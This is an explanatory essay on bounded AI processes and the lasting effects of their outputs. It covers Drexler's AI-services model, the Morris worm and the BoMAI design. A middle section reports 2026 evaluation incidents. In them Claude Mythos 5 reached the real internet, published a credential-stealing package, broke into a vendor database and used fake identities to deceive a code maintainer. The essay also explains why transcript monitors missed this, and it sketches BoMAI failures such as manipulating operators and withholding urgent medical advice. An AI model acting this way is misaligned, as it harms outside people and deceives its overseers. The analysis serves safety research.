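# Bounded AI processes with lasting effects: what limits on a task say about the consequences of its output

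## What a bounded AI process is, and what its bounds cover

A bounded AI process is a computation with a set task, a time limit and a resource limit, after which it stops. For example, someone asks a language model to write a program that sorts invoices, gives it an hour on one server, and shuts it down when the hour is over. The program is an artifact, which is anything a process leaves behind that can go on having effects, such as code, an engineering design, a text, a dataset or a newly trained model. The invoice program may run for years afterwards, on machines that the process never had access to.

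The safety of a bounded AI process depends a good deal on the reach of the artifact it produces, meaning how many people, machines or later systems the artifact affects and for how long. This is true even of a system that runs for an hour, has no goal beyond that hour and can write only to one output file.

### AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has made the fullest case for building advanced AI out of bounded processes. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from what AI systems already do, which is to perform tasks for clients, and calls these tasks services. LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Drexler thought that enough of these services, including the service of developing new ones, would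 add up to general intelligence without any general agent at the centre. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals about the future of the world and improves itself to reach them.

Drexler's favourite example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the text in another language. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described the translator as a mathematical function from character strings to character strings. It would translate better if it knew chemistry, history and human motives, but it could know all of these at a superhuman level and still have no goal beyond the text at hand. Drexler also counts more active systems as services, such as self-driving cars and battlefield planning systems, and is happy to call many of them agents, provided that they pursue bounded tasks with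 bounded goals.

The main reason to expect services to stay bounded is that clients want results soon and cheaply. Drexler argues that practical tasks, even the design of new AI systems, are naturally limited in scope and duration, and that competition penalises a system that spends resources on anything else. He also expected systems to have limited capabilities, because unused abilities cost money. On his account, an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

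That last expectation has not held up well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. Drexler's later review of the report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, acknowledges that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single general technology now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. He still thinks that general systems can fill focused roles. But the bound on such a process now mostly limits the job, and does much less to limit what the same system could do if someone gave it a different one.

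### Four meanings of "bounded"

The word "bounded" in these definitions covers several kinds of limit, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- Limited computation: the process has so many hours, steps or processors, and then it stops.
- A limited objective: the score that designers use to train or select the system depends only on the task at hand.
- Limited channels of action: the process can read certain inputs and write certain outputs, and can touch nothing else.
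- Limited effects: the difference that the process makes to the world, directly and through its artifacts, stays below some size.

When people ask for safety, they usually want limited effects. An engineer can limit a process's computation, objective and channels before it starts, and can check those limits afterwards, but even when all of them hold, they do not guarantee that the effects will be limited.

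A program that stops quickly can write one that runs forever. For example, it can print "repeat forever: do nothing" and stop within a fraction of a second. Once somebody starts the printed program, it runs until somebody stops it. A limit on steps does bound the length of the output, since a process that writes one symbol per step can write at most a thousand symbols in a thousand steps. But length is a poor guide to running time. Even if a checker could discard every program that runs forever, the longest running time among the remaining programs of a given length would still grow faster than any computable function of that length, which is a standard result in the theory of computation.

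A limited objective fails to limit effects for a different reason. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky telling him around 1990 that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, yet converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve it. Drexler therefore asks for objectives that are bounded in space, time and scope, not just narrow in subject. Suppose the invoice job meets that standard. Its episode, the period over which the designers score the system's actions, is one hour, and its score is the number of test invoices that the finished program sorts correctly. The program could get a perfect score by recognising the test invoices and returning stored answers. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. The accounts department would then receive a program built on stored answers after the scoring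 had ended.

Limits on channels rule out more consequences. A process with no network connection cannot attack a server, and Drexler is right that a component cannot pass on information it does not have. But a process needs at least one output channel to be useful, and the artifact leaves through it. When a person with far wider access installs the artifact, the program in it gets whatever permissions that person gives it, even if the process that produced it could write to only one file.

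The Morris worm of 1988, which involved no AI, shows how widely a program can spread after the work of writing it is finished. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the worm, and after its release on 2 November it spread without further help. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a "worm" as a program that runs without a host program and sends complete, working copies of itself to other computers. Morris's worm first sent 99 lines of code to each new machine, which then fetched the rest from the machine that had sent them. Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) and *The Morris Worm* (2018) both estimate that it infected about 6,000 machines within 24 hours, roughly one in ten of the just over 60,000 then on the Internet. The disruption lasted many days, yet no single process needed to run for long. *With Microscope and Tweezers*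 (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that about every three minutes the running program copied itself and exited, and the copy continued from the same place with its counts of processor time and memory reset to zero. Morris had included a check against infecting the same machine repeatedly, but it had timing flaws, and a copy marked to quit first finished collecting names of machines to attack and trying obvious passwords. Copies piled up until machines stalled. The limits that held were outside the program, which could run on only two families of computer, and programmers at Berkeley and Purdue worked out within about a day how to stop it.

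### What a bounded objective rules out

In section 8.4 of the report, Drexler writes that if a system's objective is bounded in space, time and scope, "remote and long-term effects will contribute no value and hence will be unintended", so the system will not actively optimize for them. He says the same of nearby side effects outside the task. His claim is about what the system optimizes for, and he does not say that bounded processes have bounded effects. An objective is myopic if it gives value only to what happens within the current episode or step.

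Let V(a) be the score that artifact a earns by the end of the episode, and let L(a) be everything that a causes afterwards. Optimization selects the artifact with the highest V(a). L(a) is not part of the calculation, so it cannot break a tie between two artifacts with the same V. The process is therefore indifferent to later consequences, meaning that it selects neither for nor against them.

L(a) can still be large, and good and bad consequences need not cancel out. For example, two versions of the invoice program might both sort every test invoice correctly, so that speed decides between them. Version A takes nine seconds but stores dates in a format that will overflow in three years. Version B takes ten seconds and handles dates properly. The process delivers A because it is one second faster, though no part of the process was aimed at causing the later failure. When the features that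 raise V also tend to worsen L, harder optimization will make the later consequences worse on average, without any intention to cause harm. The correlation can also run the other way, since clear and simple code tends both to pass tests and to last. Drexler's argument from zero value does not establish which correlation holds for a given task.

His further condition addresses part of this. He says that optimization will tend to reduce risk when the objective is bounded and also penalizes resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. The quantity to maximise is then something like V(a) − c·R(a) − d·H(a), where R is the resources consumed, H is the unwanted effects, and c and d are weights that the designers choose. With these penalties, stronger optimization tends to reduce unwanted consequences rather than merely not aim for them.

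Resource use is easier to penalize than later effects because it can be measured when the process stops. The date failure in version A lies three years ahead, so someone has to predict it in time for it to count against the score. For this, Drexler proposes a model trained on large bodies of text to predict human approval and disapproval. Such a model might well predict disapproval of a program that will lose track of dates, but only if the model, or a system supplying its input, has detected the flaw. There is also a tension within the condition. If designers penalize effects that occur after the episode, as an impact penalty does, the objective gives the future some weight and is no longer strictly indifferent to it.

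If the bounded objective holds, the system does not steer toward distant effects. A system with a stake in the state of the world five years from now could gain by planting something in the invoice program today and disguising it, or by keeping itself running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that a wide range of final goals would lead an agent to the same subgoals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Drexler points out that the thesis concerns agents whose goals extend into the future. For a task that ends within the hour, such subgoals only waste resources, and optimization can suppress even the planning that would lead to them. This makes output review easier. Output review is any check of an artifact by people, tests, proofs or other AI systems before the artifact is used or released. A reviewer who can rule out long-range plans still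 has to find mistakes and shortcuts, but need not assume that a capable system has hidden them for a later purpose.

This argument starts from the training objective, but a trained system's goals may not share that objective's limits. Drexler himself insists that rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) guide training and are not what the trained system seeks. If so, a short-term reward does not guarantee a short-term goal. His later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, adds that language models can show intelligence without having goals, yet readily play the part of a system that has them, pursuing bounded goals or proposing plans for world conquest depending on the prompt. This is a serious qualification because it applies to the systems that people now run as services.

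The claim is compatible with distant effects, including serious harm. Section 14 of the report, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", lists several large risks. AI services could help people build dangerous autonomous agents, give more power to people who intend harm, or disrupt employment, privacy or military security without any malice. They could supply addictive products that, in Drexler's account, please the people they harm. Services could also interact in ways that together behave like an agent nobody designed. Apart from the dangerous agents, which would be products of bounded development work, most of these risks require no system with long-range goals. For example, a game designer's AI tool could finish its task on time and within budget, yet help produce an addictive game that takes up players' evenings. Drexler writes that keeping to the services model "by no means guarantees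 benign behaviors or favorable world outcomes". In his later review, he judges that language models have made the risks in section 14 more concrete and urgent.

### Adding up the effects

A rough expression helps to locate what the bounds on a process leave out:

total effect = copies in use × years in use × effect per copy-year

A copy-year is one copy of the artifact in use for one year. Suppose an hour of computation produces the invoice program, which then runs on 10,000 machines for five years. That is 50,000 copy-years, or 438 million hours of operation if the machines run the program around the clock.

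A tiny effect per copy-year can still matter. If the program saves each owner ten minutes of work a year, it saves about 8,300 hours over 50,000 copy-years. If a flaw also gives each copy a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of corrupting a set of accounts, and each repair takes 200 hours, the expected 50 incidents take 10,000 hours to repair. The program then does more harm than good, by about 1,700 hours. Almost no individual owner would learn this from experience, because each machine has a 99.5% chance of running for all five years without an incident.

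The expression does not include the hour of computation, so halving that hour would change the total only if it changed the program. The process, and any review of its output, can affect what each copy does in a year. The number of copies depends on who installs the program, and the number of years depends on when someone replaces it. Limiting the number of copies or years does limit the effects, at least for a program that stays where people put it. If the owners first tried the program on 100 machines for a month, they would accumulate about eight copy-years, with an expected 0.008 incidents. The trial would almost certainly miss the flaw, but it would also do almost no damage.

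Simple multiplication treats the copies as independent, but a date overflow would strike all 10,000 machines on the same day, when the people who could repair them are busiest. It also takes the number of copies as given, but if an artifact copies itself, that number depends on the artifact. If each copy produces an average of R further copies, one original leads to 1 + R + R² + … copies in all. When R is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − R), which gives two copies when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth stops only when vulnerable machines run out or somebody intervenes.

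The Morris worm was in that explosive range, though it did not last. If each of its 6,000 machines stayed infected for two days (a guess, for the arithmetic only), the outbreak amounted to about 33 copy-years, compared with the invoice program's 50,000. Its damage came from a very high effect per copy-year, because infected machines could do no other work. Software that nobody notices can have a comparable total effect by accumulating many copy-years with a small effect in each.

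The expression so far covers a single run, so it also needs to include the number of runs. In his later review, Drexler observes that pressure for economy pushes language models to become smaller and more efficient, all else equal, as section 8 of his report would suggest. But greater capability also tends to increase demand, and with it the number of running instances, the resources they consume and their impact on the world, including consequences that nobody intended or expected. A firm that finds the one-hour job useful may order it a thousand times, each for a different program, and a limit on the length of a run doesn't restrict how many runs it orders.

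## A test run that published a malicious package

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The run had a set task and a time limit, and Anthropic has found no sign that the model pursued any goal beyond the task.

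### How the package reached the registry

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a practice network to retrieve hidden data called the flag. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the network and a fictional company to attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, the practice machines had a live internet connection. The model also ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, as is usual when testers measure what a model can do.

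Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, numbers the model's actions in order, up to 1,881. By action 30, the model had used credentials it found during the exercise to reach the real internet. It then read a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. By action 69, it planned to publish a package under that name, containing code to collect login credentials, and wait for the fictional company's machines to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers intended this solution, but finds it plausible that they did.

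At action 81 the model wrote that the registry's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then talked itself into being fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the issuers of the sites' genuine security certificates, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging.

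The model spent most of the session getting an account at the registry, which included a failed search for money to pay for a phone number. It published three versions of the package at around action 1,400. One of the machines that installed it was a security vendor's scanner. The scanner leaked its own credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

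The model did not know that this vendor existed when it uploaded the package. Anthropic now believes that all fifteen installers were security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. Although such vendors are better prepared for malware than most users, one of them still lost credentials.

### Which limits held

The run stayed within its limit on computation, since a single instance worked alone and stopped when its time ran out. Anthropic has since found four incidents of this kind, comprising seven runs, each taking roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. As far as anyone can tell from its conduct, the model also stayed within the limit on its objective. Anthropic found no departure from the exercise, coordination with other agents or attempt to conceal evidence.

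The limit on channels failed, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. The case is therefore little evidence against a process that is bounded in every respect, but it does show that the other two limits achieve little once a process has an open channel to the internet.

The package was a means of getting the flag before the session ended. In the notation used earlier, publishing it raises the expected V. Any later harm to other people belongs to L, which does not count, and harm to them during the session does not count either, because V depends only on getting the flag. A process that gives no weight to harm in either period has no reason to avoid using malware when it would help with the task.

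The case also narrows Drexler's argument that acquiring resources is wasted effort when a task ends within the hour. This task was hard and the session was long, so accounts, money and other people's credentials were worth pursuing before the deadline. The model did not need any goal beyond the session to seek them.

Part of the problem was that the testers gave the model the limit on channels as a description of its environment ("you have no internet access") rather than as a rule. Because the description was false, the model could interpret a working connection as part of the simulation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to confirm beforehand that a challenge has a solution. Testers are also asked to verify the network isolation before every test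 and watch each run live.

### How long the package stayed up

Anthropic has given three figures for how long the package was on PyPI. In July it said roughly one hour. Its September assessment first gave about 90 minutes, but a correction the next day changed this to less than an hour, which is compatible with the July figure. Anthropic credits PyPI's automated security systems with removing the package. It learned of the package only when it reviewed old transcripts in late July.

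The session's time limit did not restrict the package, but the package's actual exposure was tiny. Even if all fifteen machines had run it for a full hour, the total would be 15 machine-hours, or less than 0.002 copy-years.

A similar window can expose far more installs when the package is popular. PyPI (2026) describes an attack earlier in the year on LiteLLM, a package that people install 15 to 20 million times a week. The malicious version was available for 2 hours 32 minutes, and nobody reported it for the first 1 hour 19 minutes. At PyPI's figure of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been around 260,000 installs while it was available. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs were fetching the latest version, which puts the number exposed above 100,000.

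Mythos 5 chose its package name because an invented company's staff would supposedly install it. Hardly anyone else had a reason to, and that accident, rather than any limit on the run, kept the number of copies low.

PyPI checks packages after they are published. Reports from a pool of trusted outsiders triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx, another package affected by the same attack as LiteLLM. Such a system can withdraw a package quickly, but it cannot retrieve credentials that the package has already sent out.

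### Why Anthropic changed its view

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning of what the model was disposed to do. Its models had been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic said they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had withdrawn much of this assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

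The September assessment names two misalignments. The first is biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Researchers took the outputs the model had received during the run and showed them to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

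The second is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. To test for it, the researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it kept acting outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told bluntly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

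I find the next experiment the most telling for anyone who hopes to bound a process with instructions.

The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. These replays start from edited transcripts, and other language models graded most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

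Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Across all eight models tested, the rates ranged from 12% to 82%. The models faced the same kind of task and limits, so most of that variation presumably comes from differences between the models.

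The absolute rates may be too high, because the AI system running the simulation tried to draw out bad behaviour. The models also took severe actions only after describing the situation as fake in some way, which it was. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree over whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or just from greater awareness of being tested.

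Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it now thinks it released the wrong version of Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the other, partly because employees found it more usable.

### What monitoring would have caught

Anthropic then ran its monitors over the transcript to see which would have caught the run. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, catch this behaviour reliably, though Anthropic built them after the incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, would have blocked the session almost immediately because the instructions describe an attack, which is also why testers switch such filters off. A third system, which checks each proposed action in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66% of the model's actions. In a few replays,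 Mythos 5 often tried to work around these denials, but only in simple ways.

The monitor that reads transcripts after a run would probably have missed this one. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A reviewer who relies on the maker's explanation can repeat the maker's mistake, whether reviewing a transcript or a finished artifact.

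Anthropic also had to search twice for similar cases. The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including one that recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2%. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

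This is reassuring about what the models did during their runs, but it is much weaker evidence about the later effects of their artifacts. A run that never touched the internet could produce a program with a serious flaw without anything in its transcript looking like an attack.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR published a report on Anthropic's research speed on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents. No findings from that investigation appear to have been published by then. For now, the account of the package run is based mainly on Anthropic's own work, though the company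 has published the transcript so that others can check it.

### The maintainer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a related incident in the same month. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

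In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) explains that the model had wrongly assumed the project belonged to the network it was supposed to attack. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code. The model then created fake identities to assure the maintainer that the code was safe. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time.

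AISI found no real-world harm, but it thought that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant. It accepts some responsibility for the conditions, since a faulty prompt in a number of runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

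The maintainer's refusal is a success for output review. But the case shows that a process with no long-range plans to hide can still have a reason to deceive a reviewer, if the reviewer's approval would help it finish the task. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Later experiments suggest that a warning is much more effective before the attack begins than during it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Infobae reports that the rate for Mythos 5 fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when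 researchers showed it that the developers were real.

Each run had its own time limit, but some of what the agents made also carried over to later runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used them, much as agents traded messages during the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

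## An agent designed to be indifferent to what follows its episode

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is a theoretical design for an agent that has nothing to gain from power over the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the agent mathematically and prove theorems about what it learns and what it has an incentive to do. Anthropic had meant to cut Mythos 5's practice network off from the internet but failed. BoMAI's designers specify the isolation in detail, including the walls of the room, so their design is useful for examining what risks remain when the limits on objective and channels both hold.

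The design responds to a problem with reinforcement learning. A reward-maximising agent does best by controlling the source of its own reward, so a capable enough agent might take over the world, remove anyone who could interfere, and give itself maximum reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues doubt that any designer could close every loophole by specifying rewards more carefully, so they try to ensure that a takeover would come too late to bring the agent any reward.

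### The sealed room

At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen. A human operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The operator sits in the same room as the computer, and no information can leave while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends, with zero reward for every remaining step, before the door opens. There is also a time limit.

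The paper describes a room that might meet this requirement. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum, and more concrete inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. If pressure sensors detect a leak, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. According to the paper, the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

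Suppose that an episode has m steps, numbered 0 to m − 1, and that the agent has reached step j with a history h of past actions, replies and rewards. The value of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, is:

V(π) = E[ r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1) | h ]

Here r(j) is the reward at step j, and E is the expected value according to a world-model, which predicts the replies and rewards that would follow each action. At the start of each episode, the agent selects its most probable world-model and then follows a policy that maximizes V. The sum stops at the last step of the current episode, so rewards in later episodes do not count toward V.

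The authors then argue in four steps that power outside the room is useless to the agent:

1. The agent selects actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. So no change to the outside world can help the agent get more of them.

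If this is right, BoMAI is an exception to instrumental convergence, at least for power outside the room. The agent could still have an incentive to gain power inside the room, where the operator is.

### The mentor

BoMAI begins without an accurate picture of the world, and an agent that explores freely can do a lot of damage while it learns, so in some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions. Michael Cohen explained this choice in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, his 2019 post inviting objections to an early draft. He said that the cleverer exploration methods he had considered would never stop exploring, and an agent using them would have to try killing everyone in case that produced a high reward.

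The chance that the mentor takes over an episode is p = min(1, η × IG). IG is the amount of information that the agent expects to gain from watching the mentor, and η is a constant that the designers choose. The theorem on limited exploration states that, over all episodes:

E[ Σ p² ] ≤ η × Ent / (w₁ × w₂)

Ent is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs, a measure of how uncertain it is at the start. w₁ and w₂ are the prior probabilities the agent gave to the mentor's actual policy and to the true environment. The proof relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. In each episode it expects to gain at least p × IG, which is at least p²/η, so the sum of p² over all episodes must be finite.

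The mentor's share of episodes therefore shrinks towards zero, but the number of mentored episodes need not be finite. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentored episodes would grow without limit, though slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million episodes. The bound can also be very large. With η = 1, an entropy of 10, and priors of one in a thousand for both w₁ and w₂, the bound is ten million, which allows up to 40 million episodes in which the mentor has at least an even chance of taking over.

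A further theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the authors expect it to earn far more. These results require the true environment to be among the world-models the agent considers. In effect, BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody can build it as written. The authors hope its safety features will carry over to practical systems.

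### The safety theorem and its assumption

The four-step argument is about how the agent's rewards actually work, but the agent acts on what its world-model predicts. The paper raises a particular concern about one mistaken model. The operator types in a reward, and the computer stores it in memory. According to the mistaken model, the agent's reward is whatever number the memory holds, even if something changes that number later. An agent with this model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually tampers with the memory. As long as nothing has tampered with the memory, the mistaken model fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

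Experience can't decide between these world-models, so the agent's prior beliefs favor the ones that use less memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program with limited working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior probability includes a factor β^Space, where Space is the memory used during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra memory cells make a model 1,024 times less probable. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode is over, and an agent that believes such a model has no reason to try to influence the outside world.

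A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions during that episode. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. If this assumption is true, then by the safety theorem, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches one as β approaches zero.

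To probe the assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for testing agents. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the above-median performers and compared its widest layer with the number of variables in the environment. The widest layers had 8 to 24 units in environments with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in two versions of a walking task with 24 variables.

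According to the paper, this does not settle the matter. The fourfold difference between two tasks with the same number of variables suggests that width depends on much besides size. The assumption also concerns an environment and a larger one that contains it, and the paper reports finding no existing data on such pairs.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about the agent's behaviour before it settles on benign models. Informally, the authors expect it to learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could teach it this directly.

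*How BoMAI Might fail*, a critical post on the design, describes how a guarantee that holds only "eventually" could allow a disaster first. Suppose an angel blocks each of the agent's plans for world takeover just as the episode ends. If those plans earn slightly less reward within the episode than other plans, the agent will stop trying them after a finite number of failures, and the angel will no longer be needed. But there is no angel, so the first workable plan succeeds. When a commenter raised a related worry about the 2019 draft, Cohen replied that he had deliberately looked for a proof that did not rely on the agent trying dangerous plans and failing. In the later version, the memory penalty is supposed to remove the need for such failures, which makes the Space Requirements Assumption very important.

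### What leaves the room

When the door opens, the operator walks out having read the agent's answer, and the safety theorem does not limit what happens next. A benign world-model rules out a link from outside events back to the agent's reward, but the answer can still have large effects on the outside world.

The paper acknowledges part of this problem. BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. The paper does not consider this failure dangerous, so it argues that people can safely keep adjusting the setup until it works. In a later episode, for example, better-informed operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. But this approach relies on someone finding the fault before it causes serious harm. If a proposal takes two years to go wrong, people may have built a great deal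 on it by then.

*How BoMAI Might fail* gives a more alarming example. The agent might find a very convincing case that people should do whatever AI systems want. Presenting it would be an excellent way to get full reward from the operator, who could then leave the room and repeat it until it spread widely. The scenario is speculative, but every premise of the four-step argument could hold throughout. All the shielding is designed to keep information from leaving the room, and none of it protects the operator from what is on the screen.

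Wei Dai, one of Cohen's prize-winning commenters, raised a more ordinary case. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, giving it would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. The agent therefore gains from keeping the operator in the room, even though it gains nothing from the illness itself. In an episode of 60 steps, the agent could lose up to 59 points by answering truthfully at the first step.

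This example challenges the claim in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) that BoMAI would keep doing whatever task people wanted even if it became omniscient. Cohen had already conceded in the discussion that his wording was "a bit sloppy". The operator has to be able to reward the task without leaving, and "give an answer that sounds plausible" fits that requirement better than "give the true answer to a difficult question". The introduction to the 2021 version drops the claim.

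The 2021 paper treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI might threaten damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care about the outside world. The paper replies that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing. That is a good answer to an explicit threat, but it doesn't help an operator who leaves with a plan that has a hidden flaw, because the operator doesn't know there is a reason not to act on it. If operators guarded against this by never acting on BoMAI's answers, there would be little point in having it.

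The paper offers two variants that aim for correct answers. In the first, two agents debate in front of the operator inside the same sealed room, and both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that a convincing falsehood is harder to defend when a capable opponent is looking for its weaknesses.

In the second variant, the operator gives no reward. At the end of the episode, the operator estimates the probability c of some event, and the agent scores log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it does not. If the event happens, an estimate of 90% scores about −0.11 and an estimate of 50% scores −0.69, so the agent does best by giving the operator information that improves predictions. The agent learns about the outcomes from a log of past events, and the design prevents it from modelling the log as something its actions could change. This should make deception less attractive, but it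 would expose a plan's delayed harm only if the questions happened to concern that harm.

### Ignoring later effects and avoiding them

Suppose a town asks BoMAI for a plan to treat its water supply. Plan A scores 0.95 but slowly corrodes the pipes and poisons the town two years later. Plan B costs slightly more and scores 0.94, but does no harm. If the operator scores the plans without accounting for the corrosion, BoMAI delivers plan A. If both plans scored 0.95, it might deliver either, because the paper specifies that it breaks ties arbitrarily.

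An objective could treat the later harm in other ways. Let D be the size of the harm, so that D is 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B, and let the agent maximise V + k × D. A positive k rewards the harm, a k of zero gives it no weight, and a negative k penalises it. Swapping the two plans' scores gives a useful second case to compare with the original.

| Attitude to later harm | k | A scores 0.95, B scores 0.94 | A scores 0.94, B scores 0.95 |
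|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards it | +0.1 | A (1.05 against 0.94) | A (1.04 against 0.95) |
| Ignores it | 0 | A (0.95 against 0.94) | B (0.95 against 0.94) |
| Penalizes it | −0.1 | B (0.94 against 0.85) | B (0.95 against 0.84) |

An indifferent agent will not give up even 0.01 of its reward either to poison the town or to save it. This is an improvement on an agent that will accept a lower score to cause harm. But how often an indifferent agent causes harm depends on how common harmful plans are among those that score best. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible plans are harmful. If the harm is unrelated to the score, the best-scoring plan has a 1% chance of being harmful. But the corrosion might come from a cheap chemical that also makes a plan score higher. If all ten harmful plans were among the top twenty, in random order, the chance would be 50%.

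Designers who want the agent to avoid harm need something like an impact penalty. A well-known proposal is attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score for taking action a in state s is:

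R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

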